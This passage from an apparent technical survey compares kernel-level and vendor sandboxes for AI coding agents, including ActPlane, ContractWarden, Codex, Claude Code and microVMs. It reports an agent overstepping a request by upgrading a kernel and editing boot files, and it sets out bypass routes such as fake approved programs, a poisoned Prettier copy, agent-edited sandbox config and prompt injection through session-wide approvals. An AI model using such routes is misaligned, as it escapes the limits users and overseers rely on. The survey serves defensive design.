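When a rule fires, the kernel reports the rule's number to a program outside the kernel, which looks up the reason and passes it to the agent through the harness. In this example, the agent would read that it has to run `save-settings` first, instead of seeing only "Permission denied". This helps an agent that made a mistake, but it could also help a hostile agent by telling it exactly which condition to satisfy. If the rule matches only a program's name, an agent could probably write an empty program called `save-settings` and run that.

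A privileged process loads the first rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents but cannot remove or weaken the ones it inherited. So an attacker who controls the agent while it writes its own rules can at worst leave it with only the inherited rules.

### ActPlane's results

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the rules. For each rule, a model produced two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it, which made 190 sequences, 114 of them violations. For each rule, one violation was direct, one happened inside a script, and one was hidden behind a command that looked harmless. Another model judged the outcomes, and people reviewed a sample of its judgements.

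| Method | Violations resolved (of 114) | Wrong interventions (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Patterns that match the text of tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Information-flow rules on tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The headline claim that ActPlane produces 2.0 to 3.2 times as many correct outcomes comes from dividing 86 by 44 and by 27. The 3.2 figure compares ActPlane with a version of itself that gives no reasons. Compared with the three methods that work on tool calls, ActPlane produces 2.0 to 2.3 times as many correct outcomes.

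The judge counted a violation as "resolved" if the agent learned of it and tried to comply, which is narrower than preventing it. The version without explanations detected about 75% of violations, close to the full version's 77%, but its agents often failed to correct themselves. Some of those operations may still have failed, because a refusal blocks an operation whether or not the agent understands it. The experiment is strong evidence that explanations help a cooperative agent, but weaker evidence about stopping a hostile one.

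ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sequences that obeyed the rules, 17 times because the rules were too broad. Rules that were too narrow let violations through. After the translating model saw the failures and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 missed cases correctly. This result is probably optimistic because the revised rules were tested on the same cases that prompted the revision.

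The safety test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that other researchers built. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. The rest involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a service that the kernel hooks did not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

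The 74% applies to tasks that themselves ask for something harmful, such as sending credentials to an outsider. A model wrote each task's rules after reading the request, so the danger was visible before the agent started. With prompt injection, the request is innocent and the harmful instruction arrives later in a file or a web page, so rules written from the request might well not mention it.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a recorded agent session by 1.9% and a Linux kernel compilation by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements. The agent session slowed less because it included time spent waiting for the model.

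The hooks that Zheng and colleagues list cover starting programs, using files and making connections, but not loading a module, mounting a disk or restarting the machine. A rule could stop the agent from running `modprobe`, but the agent could avoid the rule by running another program that makes the same system call. ActPlane's defences also depend on the agent lacking `CAP_BPF`, which would let it tamper with the eBPF programs. ActPlane therefore offers little protection against an agent that has permission to change the kernel directly.

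### ContractWarden: a contract that a person confirms

ContractWarden uses a much smaller policy and gives the final decision to a person. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, have the user list the files and directories that matter. For each one, a model suggests one of three options, and the user confirms or changes it:

- **allow:** ContractWarden adds no restriction.
- **deny:** the agent cannot open, change, rename or delete the file.
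- **no_egress:** the agent can use the file, but any process that reads it loses network access.

The launcher then creates the agent's process but makes it wait. A privileged service installs the contract, attaches it to that exact process, and reads it back to check it. The launcher lets the agent run only if every step succeeds, so untrusted code never runs without a contract.

The kernel keeps a pair of values (*L*, *E*) for each process and file. *L* records which tasks have influenced it, and *E* is 1 if it is subject to the network ban. When information may have passed from one to the other, the kernel combines the pairs:

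(*L*₁, *E*₁) ⊔ (*L*₂, *E*₂) = (*L*₁ ∨ *L*₂, *E*₁ ∨ *E*₂)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a 1 in either pair gives a 1 in the result. Suppose `customers.csv` has the option no_egress:

1. Process A reads `customers.csv`. The kernel allows this and sets A's *E* to 1.
2. A opens `notes.txt` for writing, and the file's *E* becomes 1.
3. Process B, which has never touched the customer file, reads `notes.txt`. B's *E* becomes 1.
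4. B tries to connect to a server, and the kernel refuses.

The ban also passes through pipes and through local sockets between programs. It stays in place when a process starts a new program, and the agent cannot remove it. The kernel checks for the ban when a process creates a socket, connects, or sends data. Without the last check, a process could connect first, read the customer file, and then send it through the open connection.

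This is a better fit for how agents work than BPFence's separate record for each process. But it can be too restrictive. The kernel doesn't check what A wrote in `notes.txt`, so B loses network access even if the notes contain no customer data.

The design has two other likely effects that Cui and colleagues did not test. Most harnesses send command output to a model on the vendor's servers. If the harness runs under the contract and receives output from a command that read `customers.csv`, the ban should pass through the pipe and cut the harness off from its model. The prototype cannot make an exception for one address. A broker that serves several agents through a local socket could also pick up the ban from one agent and pass it to the others in its replies. Running a separate broker process for each agent should reduce this problem.

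*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a related system, only records how influence spreads between processes and files. It marks a parent process when a marked child exits, since an unnecessary mark in a record only takes up some of an investigator's time. ContractWarden deliberately avoids marking the parent because that could impose an unnecessary ban and stop it from working.

### ContractWarden's tests and its comparison with ActPlane

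Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests and ran each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests cover, for example, whether the ban passes through each type of connection between programs, and whether a new process that reuses an old process number wrongly inherits the old process's restrictions. The repetitions show that the result is reliable, but only for 19 cases.

A fixed version of ActPlane went through the same 19 tests once each. It passed 9, failed 3, passed 4 in part, did not support 2, and behaved differently by design in 1. Cui and colleagues say that the score is not a fair ranking, because the tests follow ContractWarden's aims and don't cover much of what ActPlane's language can express. Still, ActPlane had no check when a process sends data, which is an important gap because a rule meant to keep secret keys off the network would fail if the process connected before it read them.

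The speed measurements seem to contradict ActPlane's own:

| Test | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| File operations, virtual machine | 12–13% slower | 33–61% slower |
| File operations, physical machine | 36–62% slower | 137–179% slower |
| Agent session and kernel compilation, measured by ActPlane's developers | – | 1.9–8.4% slower |

The first two rows come from programs that do little except open and read files, so they show the worst-case overhead. In a separate test, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond to each cycle of opening, reading and closing a file. A person using an agent would hardly notice that delay, but it might slow a busy file server.

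### ClawLess: permissions as logic

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, start from the assumption that an agent will eventually turn malicious. A developer writes the policy in logic, and software checks it before the agent runs. The model has three levels of trust, called scopes: the sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent itself, and the monitor that supervises both. *P*(*e*, *s*) is the set of permissions that scope *s* has over *e*, which may be a file, a process, a network socket or a device. For every *e*, the policy must satisfy

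*P*(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Agent) ⊆ *P*(*e*, Monitor)

so a script never has a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent never has one that the monitor lacks.

The permissions are Read, Write, Append, Visible and NoExecute. Visible lets the agent refer to a password file, for instance to log in to a service, without seeing its contents. NoExecute is a restriction written as a permission, because the more trusted scopes should not risk running unknown programs. Lu and colleagues give the agent NoExecute for downloaded scripts, so the agent cannot run them itself. The sandbox can lack NoExecute without breaking the rule above, so the scripts run there.

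A policy can also change over time. One rule bars the agent from writing to outgoing sockets once it has read a sensitive file. Under the scope rule, the ban then extends to scripts in the sandbox. Because the ban applies to the whole agent, ClawLess does not need to follow the data from process to process, as ContractWarden does. As written, however, the rule covers only files that the agent reads, so a developer would need a similar rule for files that a script reads.

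Before the agent starts, a solver checks whether the configuration contradicts the stated rules. If a developer has let the agent run downloaded scripts directly, the solver reports it. A compiler then translates the permissions into rules about system calls. For example, `sendfile` copies data from one file to another file or a socket, so it needs Read on the source and Write on the destination. Lu and colleagues argue that Linux's system calls have become stable enough for a complete translation. But someone would probably have to keep the translation up to date, since outdated seccomp filters miss the newer calls for mounting file systems.

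Enforcement is the least convincing part of ClawLess. It runs the agent on a user-space kernel, a program that handles most of the agent's system calls so that they rarely reach the host's kernel. A BPF program checks each call at a tracepoint as the call begins. Galletta lists tracepoints among the places where a program can only observe, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how a failed check stops the call. The user-space kernel could presumably block it. The solver checks that the policy is consistent with its stated rules, but not that the BPF programs carry it out. ClawLess has no published measurements of security or speed, so it is best read as a design.

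### Who writes the policy

The four systems differ in who decides what the agent may do, and so in which mistakes they are likely to make.

| System | Who writes the policy | A likely mistake | What must be trusted besides the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | A model, from instructions that people wrote | A rule that is too broad or too narrow | The eBPF engine, the first set of rules, and the process that loads them |
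| ContractWarden | A person, from a model's suggestions | A file missing from the list | The privileged service, its eBPF programs, and the person |
| ClawLess | A developer | A rule that nobody thought to state | The user-space kernel, the BPF programs, and the policy compiler |
| Tether | A policy author, with labels for each task | A sensitive file without a label | The system-call tracer, the network proxy, and the code that interprets their records |

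A model translated all 607 enforceable rules in the ActPlane study for about three cents each, but ActPlane's tests found that models make some rules too strict and others too permissive. Zheng and colleagues say a bug in ActPlane's compiler could weaken only the rules an agent writes for itself. But the rules that bind the agent also pass through a compiler before the agent starts, so a bug there could weaken them too.

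A solver or a proof can find a contradiction in a policy, but it can't identify a file that nobody mentioned. For example, Tether's policy language makes it possible to prove that no permitted sequence of actions reads a sensitive file and then uses the network, but the proof depends on someone having marked the file as sensitive. In ContractWarden, a person must make that choice for every file on the list, and Cui and colleagues have not yet studied how well people do this or how soon they stop paying attention.

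Some policies are hard to state in any of these systems. Roy runs a coding agent on fluid simulation software and wants the compiler to read confidential files that the agent may not read. The agent starts the compiler, so if labels pass from parent to child process, the compiler gets the agent's label and the build fails. If the compiler is given an exception, the agent can run it in a mode that prints the file. Roy surveyed existing mechanisms and found none that would stop the agent from gaining access by starting an approved program. A broker could build the software under another account and return only the results, but it would have to filter the compiler errors, because they quote lines of the source code, and the agent needs those errors to correct its work.

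### From test sets to real use

Researchers who write their own tests tend to test what their system was built to do. In ActPlane's comparison, two-thirds of the violations happened inside scripts or behind harmless-looking commands, where checks on tool calls do worst. All the methods did about equally well on direct violations, so ActPlane's lead would shrink for an agent that mostly commits those. Nobody has measured how often real agents break rules directly.

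The evidence for Tether is somewhat better, because its developers tested it with a single policy on two sets of coding tasks built by other researchers. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's network requests, and infers what the command did from its system calls. It keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. Tether blocked every attack that its developers counted as within its scope, and wrongly refused 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. At the higher rate, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see about one wrong refusal daily. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data, and attacks through databases and background services, which Tether can only block entirely. Like Sandlock's reversible file changes, Tether's disposable copy cannot undo a change to the kernel.

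Roy's records show how a policy can interfere with ordinary work, although they concern a harness that matches the text of commands. The harness refused 64 requests in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together and only one contained a forbidden term, so the harness also refused commands that no rule prohibited. A kernel check would not have this fault, because it can refuse one operation and let the others run.

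None of the tests gave an agent a legitimate reason to change the kernel. ContractWarden assumes that the agent has neither root nor any capability for managing the kernel, and the adversary in Tether's design cannot alter the monitor. An administrator could use these systems to let an agent tune settings, but would have to leave the privileged write to a broker and use the labels to decide which agents may call it. That combination remains untested, and as in Agent libOS, labels from untrusted logs could leave the agent unable to change any setting.

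## Practice: sandboxes, separate kernels and incidents

Most users of coding agents rely on the vendor's sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the agent's commands on the user's own machine, where they run under the same kernel as the machine's other programs. Other tools give the agent its own kernel. The difference matters most when the agent is meant to change kernel state, because a sandbox on a shared kernel has to block nearly all such changes.

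### What the Codex sandbox allows

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each command under a permission profile, a named set of rules about files and the network. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, explains the built-in profile for working on a project:

| Access | Default | What the default costs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Inside the project, where `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only | The agent can still alter all the other code in the project |
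| Reading | Almost everything the user can read | Files elsewhere that contain passwords or API keys are readable too |
| Network | None | Commands cannot download the packages that a project needs |

The two read-only folders matter because their contents take effect outside the sandbox. Git runs the scripts in `.git/hooks` automatically, and `.codex/config.toml` holds Codex's own settings. An agent that could edit these files might get its code run without restrictions, or loosen its own rules for the next session. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also protects a third folder, `.agents`. If a project's `.git` is a file that points to the real Git directory, Codex protects that directory as well.

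OpenAI gives Codex broad read access because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine. A user can deny access to particular files, such as all those ending in `.env`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on Linux and Windows may have to search for the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit the search depth. Passwords in a matching file below that depth would presumably stay readable.

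If a user turns on the network in Codex, commands get unrestricted access to it unless the user also sets up Codex's proxy, which permits only listed destinations.

OpenAI says that harm remains possible even with every default in place, and gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies source code. Many projects keep a copy of Prettier in a folder that Git usually ignores. An agent could insert malicious code into that copy, and the change might not appear in Git's list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has permission to write one file, which gives it the authority to do almost anything the user can.

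For this reason, OpenAI treats the sandbox and the model's training as complementary. The sandbox limits what a command can access, and training is meant to make the model use that access as the user intends. Training probably makes attacks like the Prettier one rarer, but it does not reduce what a misled model could do. An administrator who needs a firm limit should therefore rely only on the sandbox.

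Under the default profile, the agent can make almost no kernel changes. The files under `/proc/sys` are outside the project, and the agent normally runs under an ordinary account. Codex's seccomp filter on Linux normally requires `no_new_privs`, so `sudo` should fail too. An agent that needs to raise the limit on open files therefore has to ask to run its command outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the profile no longer applies to that command. The sandbox itself has no setting between refusing all kernel changes and letting a command make any change the user's account allows.

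A Codex rule can let commands that begin with certain words run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI recommends such rules over widening the sandbox when a task needs a specific exception. A user could write a rule for a command that calls the `vm.swappiness` broker, and the broker would check the value. The command's program would have to be in a folder that the agent cannot write to, or the agent could replace it.

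### How each operating system enforces the limits

On macOS, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox, with rules that match the chosen mode. On Linux, it uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system, and falls back to Landlock. Like Sandlock, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the policy.

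Bubblewrap's strongest mode depends on user namespaces, which some distributions restrict. It may also fail inside a Docker container that blocks the operations it needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox. A malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, so OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted code.

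Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025 Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. The engineers considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer is a strong sandbox for a program whose needs are known beforehand. A coding agent runs whatever compilers and tools the task turns out to require.
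- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It isolates programs well, but Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity labels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the whole project as less trusted, and then any less trusted process on the machine could write to it.

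Codex's developers built their own Windows sandbox around SIDs, the identifiers Windows uses to list who may access a file. Codex creates a SID that belongs to no person, gives it write access to the project, and denies it write access to the protected folders. It then runs each command with a token that makes Windows allow a write only if both the command's account and a SID on the token's restricted list have write access.

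This worked for files but not for the network. The first version used environment variables to redirect web traffic to a dead address, but programs could ignore them. Windows Firewall could not apply a rule to the invented SID, and a rule for the user's account would also have cut off the user's own programs. Codex now creates two extra accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Someone with administrator rights has to approve the set-up.

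A broker or audit log that identifies programs by user ID also could not distinguish the agent from its user unless the agent had its own account.

### Claude Code's sandbox and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes similar limits for Claude Code, but the user has to turn them on. Sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, apart from protected paths. They can read most of the machine, including the folder that normally holds SSH keys. Their network traffic goes through a proxy whose list of allowed sites starts empty. The user's permission settings determine what happens to requests for other sites. Commands also inherit any passwords stored in Claude Code's environment variables unless the user changes a setting.

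The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so blocking a folder in the sandbox does not stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. The agent can also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox, though a strict mode turns this off. When Li and colleagues tested coding agents, the file tool blocked a write that the shell allowed. In Claude Code, a file tool can also allow access that the sandbox denies to the shell.

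On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user installs it inside WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel. An administrator who deploys one settings file to both Macs and Windows machines could therefore get sandboxing on only some of them.

### Authority for a single tool call

In both products, the limits usually last for a whole session. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox from nolabs that sets limits for each tool call. A call can access only the files and network destinations it needs, and its authority expires when the call finishes. Nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A process cannot lift the restrictions they place on it. Presumably each call runs as a new process, so its authority ends when that process exits.

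Nono also keeps real credentials away from tools. The tool receives a stand-in, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved services. An attacker who tricks the agent into printing its environment gets only the stand-in. The attacker could still trick the agent into sending a harmful request to an approved service, because the proxy would add the real credential to that request too.

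Nono has fine-grained policies for each command and sophisticated credential management, according to an engineer at Datadog, which uses it. The engineer calls it the only sandbox with both, but Strands Box, an AWS product in developer preview, comes close. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through checkpoints that share one history of events. A rule can allow an upload only after the tests pass, or refuse web requests once the agent has read customer data. However, if the user grants the agent direct access to a folder, reads and writes there bypass the checkpoints and are missing from the history.

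Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes, including two interpreters, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. This is a weakness under Anderson's third requirement, because interpreters are large and hard to verify.

### A kernel that the agent may break

Containers share the host's kernel, so letting an agent change kernel state from inside one exposes the whole machine. Two common ways to add another kernel are gVisor and microVMs. gVisor, a user-space kernel of the kind ClawLess relies on, handles most of a program's system calls itself. A microVM runs a complete Linux kernel on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

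| What the agent does | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a memory setting | Fails, or affects the whole machine | Cannot change the host's setting | Affects only the microVM |
| Loads a faulty kernel module | Fails, or can crash the machine | Fails, because gVisor does not run Linux kernel code | Can crash only the microVM |
| Exploits a bug in the Linux kernel | May take over the machine | Must first get past gVisor | Must then get past the hypervisor |

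The last row has become more important. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI found hundreds of Linux kernel flaws that give an ordinary user root access. According to the article, OpenAI's researchers recommend extra layers such as gVisor and Firecracker, which runs microVMs.

A microVM is the only one of these in which an agent can load modules, replace the scheduler and corrupt the boot files without harming the host. SchedCP tested its schedulers in a microVM for this reason. But if the user wants the host itself to run faster, a broker or a person still has to transfer the successful change to it.

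Fedora Magazine gives a complete recipe for running Claude Code in a microVM with Podman, a container tool. The commands are almost the same as for a container, and the microVM starts in a few hundred milliseconds. This microVM always starts as root, so the recipe switches to an ordinary account before launching the agent. Someone who wanted the agent to experiment with the kernel could skip that step.

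The recipe's separate kernel does not protect the project folder, which the microVM shares with the host so that the agent can edit the code. The user's editor works on the same files outside the microVM, so OpenAI's Prettier attack would succeed without any flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. The shared folder also appears to include the microVM's configuration file. An agent that edited this file could give itself access to more of the host's folders the next time the user started the microVM, much like the agent in the access matrix that owned its own policy file. Keeping the configuration outside the project, or sharing it read-only, would prevent this.

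Credentials and network access also need their own limits. The recipe stores the user's Claude credentials inside the microVM and doesn't restrict the network, so an attacker who misled the agent could try to send the credentials out. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes passwords available while a set-up stage installs the project's packages, then removes the passwords before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default.

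Another approach is to leave the harness on the host and run only its commands elsewhere. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that do this, for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Commands run in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. This should keep the harness's credentials away from the commands. But tools that the harness runs itself, such as Claude Code's Read tool, would still run on the host.

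The hypervisor is the last layer to guard. Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM does not provide perfect isolation and recommends running software that may be dangerous in a full virtual machine or one in the cloud.

### What a separate kernel costs

Most of the work of running an agent in a virtual machine is in preparing it. Somebody has to reproduce the user's tools and settings inside it, which OpenAI gives as a reason for restricting commands on the user's existing system instead. A microVM also needs its own memory. The Fedora recipe reserves 4 gigabytes and four processor cores, because the kernel may run short of memory with the small default allocation and kill the agent's programs.

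Some sellers claim that separate kernels add negligible overhead. Alex Zenla of Edera, which sells a system that gives every workload its own kernel, told LinuxInsider that a shared kernel is unfit for running agents from many customers on one server. The article credits Edera's product with "near-zero overhead" but gives no measurements. Zenla also cites a benchmark in which two leading models escaped from containers about half the time. That result supports the case against containers, but it doesn't show whether Edera's product would have stopped the models from escaping.

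Her warning about graphics processors is easier to accept, because it also applies to products like her own. The drivers for these chips are often large, proprietary and part of the kernel, so one bug in a driver can give an attacker access to all of the host's memory. If an agent needs a graphics processor to run AI models in its sandbox, the administrator has to decide how to provide access to it.

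### How the defaults compare with NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* in January 2026. The guidance lists three controls as mandatory and recommends several others. The table compares most of these controls with the two vendors' defaults on a user's own machine.

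| NVIDIA's control | Codex | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory: block network access except to known sites | Yes, no access at all | Yes for shell commands, depending on the user's permission settings |
| Mandatory: block writes outside the project | Yes, apart from temporary folders | Yes for shell commands, apart from temporary and added folders |
| Mandatory: block writes to the agent's configuration | Yes, for its protected folders | Yes for shell commands, for its protected paths |
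| Recommended: block reads outside the project | No | No |
| Recommended: put hooks and tool servers in the sandbox too | Not tool servers, which have separate controls | No |
| Recommended: use a separate kernel | No | No |

Both products roughly meet the mandatory list for shell commands, but neither meets these recommended controls by default. The guidance is based on the team's experience rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how many attacks each control would stop. The team's main argument is still sound. A harness can inspect a command before it starts but not what the command then launches, while the operating system's limits cover every process.

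The list is meant for an agent that edits code, where a separate kernel is reasonably optional. If an agent has permission to load modules or eBPF programs, a separate kernel should probably be mandatory, because the agent may be able to disable the other controls.

### When a person has to approve

A sandbox handles actions that someone could decide about in advance. Other actions, such as a download or `sudo` command that a task turns out to need, require approval. By default, Codex asks the user before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. It also asks before any tool call labelled as destructive, but this safeguard works only if the tool's developer labels calls honestly.

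NVIDIA warns that people who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. The concern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wiesen and Fedora Magazine report only that constant approval is tedious, and none of the three sources gives data on whether users become more likely to approve a harmful request after seeing many others.

OpenAI and NVIDIA disagree about how long an approval should last. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, says that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. NVIDIA requires a new approval every time an action would break the isolation, and says that allowing something once and then running it many times is not an adequate control. For example, a user might approve `sysctl`, the usual command for changing kernel settings, so that the agent can adjust `vm.swappiness`. If the approval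 covers the command for the whole session, an instruction hidden in a log file could later make the agent set `panic_on_oom` without asking again. Under NVIDIA's rule, the agent would have to ask again, and the user could refuse the change if they read the request. Kernel changes are usually rare, so the extra requests add little work.

OpenAI reduces the number of approval questions by sending many of them to another model, which receives the planned action and recent context. According to OpenAI, this reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions. It refuses anything it rates as a critical risk, and if the review fails or runs out of time, the action does not run. But the reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, so it would never check the change to Prettier. Its input may also include the hostile text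 that misled the agent. The two keys in Saltzer and Schroeder's example protect a safe because different people hold them, and two language models given the same page are less independent than those people.

Fixed rules reduce approval requests further. One of OpenAI's published rules lets Codex run `kubectl get`, which shows the state of a server cluster, outside the sandbox without approval. The rule's stated purpose is inspection for debugging, but as written it would presumably also match `kubectl get secrets`, which retrieves stored passwords if the user's account has access to them.

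Some actions are too dangerous to depend on a tired user's approval. NVIDIA recommends that companies keep a list of files outside the project that no approval can unlock, and that nobody be able to approve an agent's changes to its own configuration. OpenAI similarly bars its staff from running Codex without a sandbox. An administrator could reasonably add the boot configuration and the module signing key to the list NVIDIA recommends.

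### Agent-written code in a running kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a tool that lets an agent help write code for a live Linux kernel. OpenAI describes it as a way to protect a server from a known flaw until a patch is installed. The agent investigates the flaw and writes a shield, a small eBPF program that blocks the operation an attacker would need. The security team can first run the shield in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. If an operator approves the shield, the system checks its signature and the eBPF verifier examines it before it takes effect. A hardware security chip helps keep a record of each shield loaded or removed.

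This resembles SchedCP, except that a person makes the final decision, whereas SchedCP relies on a token. Running the shield on trial without blocking can reveal that it would reject legitimate requests, a problem the verifier does not check for. The trial will miss any kind of request that doesn't arrive while it is running.

The evidence so far is one test, in which Codex wrote a shield that added an input check to part of Java. The team attached it to a running Elasticsearch database, where it stopped an attack without a restart. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* notes that the project's own builders designed and ran this test. Shirudo is still a pre-release, and production use requires a specially patched kernel. One of its engineers has also said his team often finds flaws for which the kernel has no suitable place to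 attach a shield.

### An agent that left a computer unable to start

The best-known case of an agent damaging a machine's boot state happened in 2024, with none of these controls in place. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had built an agent on Anthropic's Claude that could run shell commands. He did not know his desktop computer's network address, so he asked the agent to connect to the machine, then walked away. The agent found the computer, logged in, upgraded the software, including the Linux kernel, and edited the boot loader's configuration. By the time Shlegeris returned, it had gone well beyond his request. He was amused enough to let it continue, and afterwards the computer would not start.

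No attacker was involved, and nothing suggests the agent had a hidden aim. It finished the task and kept working. A sandbox like Codex's would have asked before connecting to the desktop, but Shlegeris would surely have agreed, since he wanted the connection. A sandbox on his laptop could not then have limited what the agent did on the desktop, so the limit had to be on the desktop itself, such as an account that could log in but not use `sudo`. Restarting the desktop could not undo the damage because the agent had changed the boot files.

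In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached systems outside their intended limits.

Reports like these show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without trouble. A single report of an unbootable desktop is compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred sessions or one in ten million. The reports also overrepresent obvious failures. People tend to report a computer that won't start, but they may never notice that an agent chose a poor memory setting and made a server 5% slower.

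Companies could measure the rate from their own records. The logs that OpenAI collects from Codex include user requests, approval decisions, command results and blocked network connections. A company that also saved the kernel settings and boot files before and after each session could count how many sessions changed them, and how many of those changes someone had to reverse.
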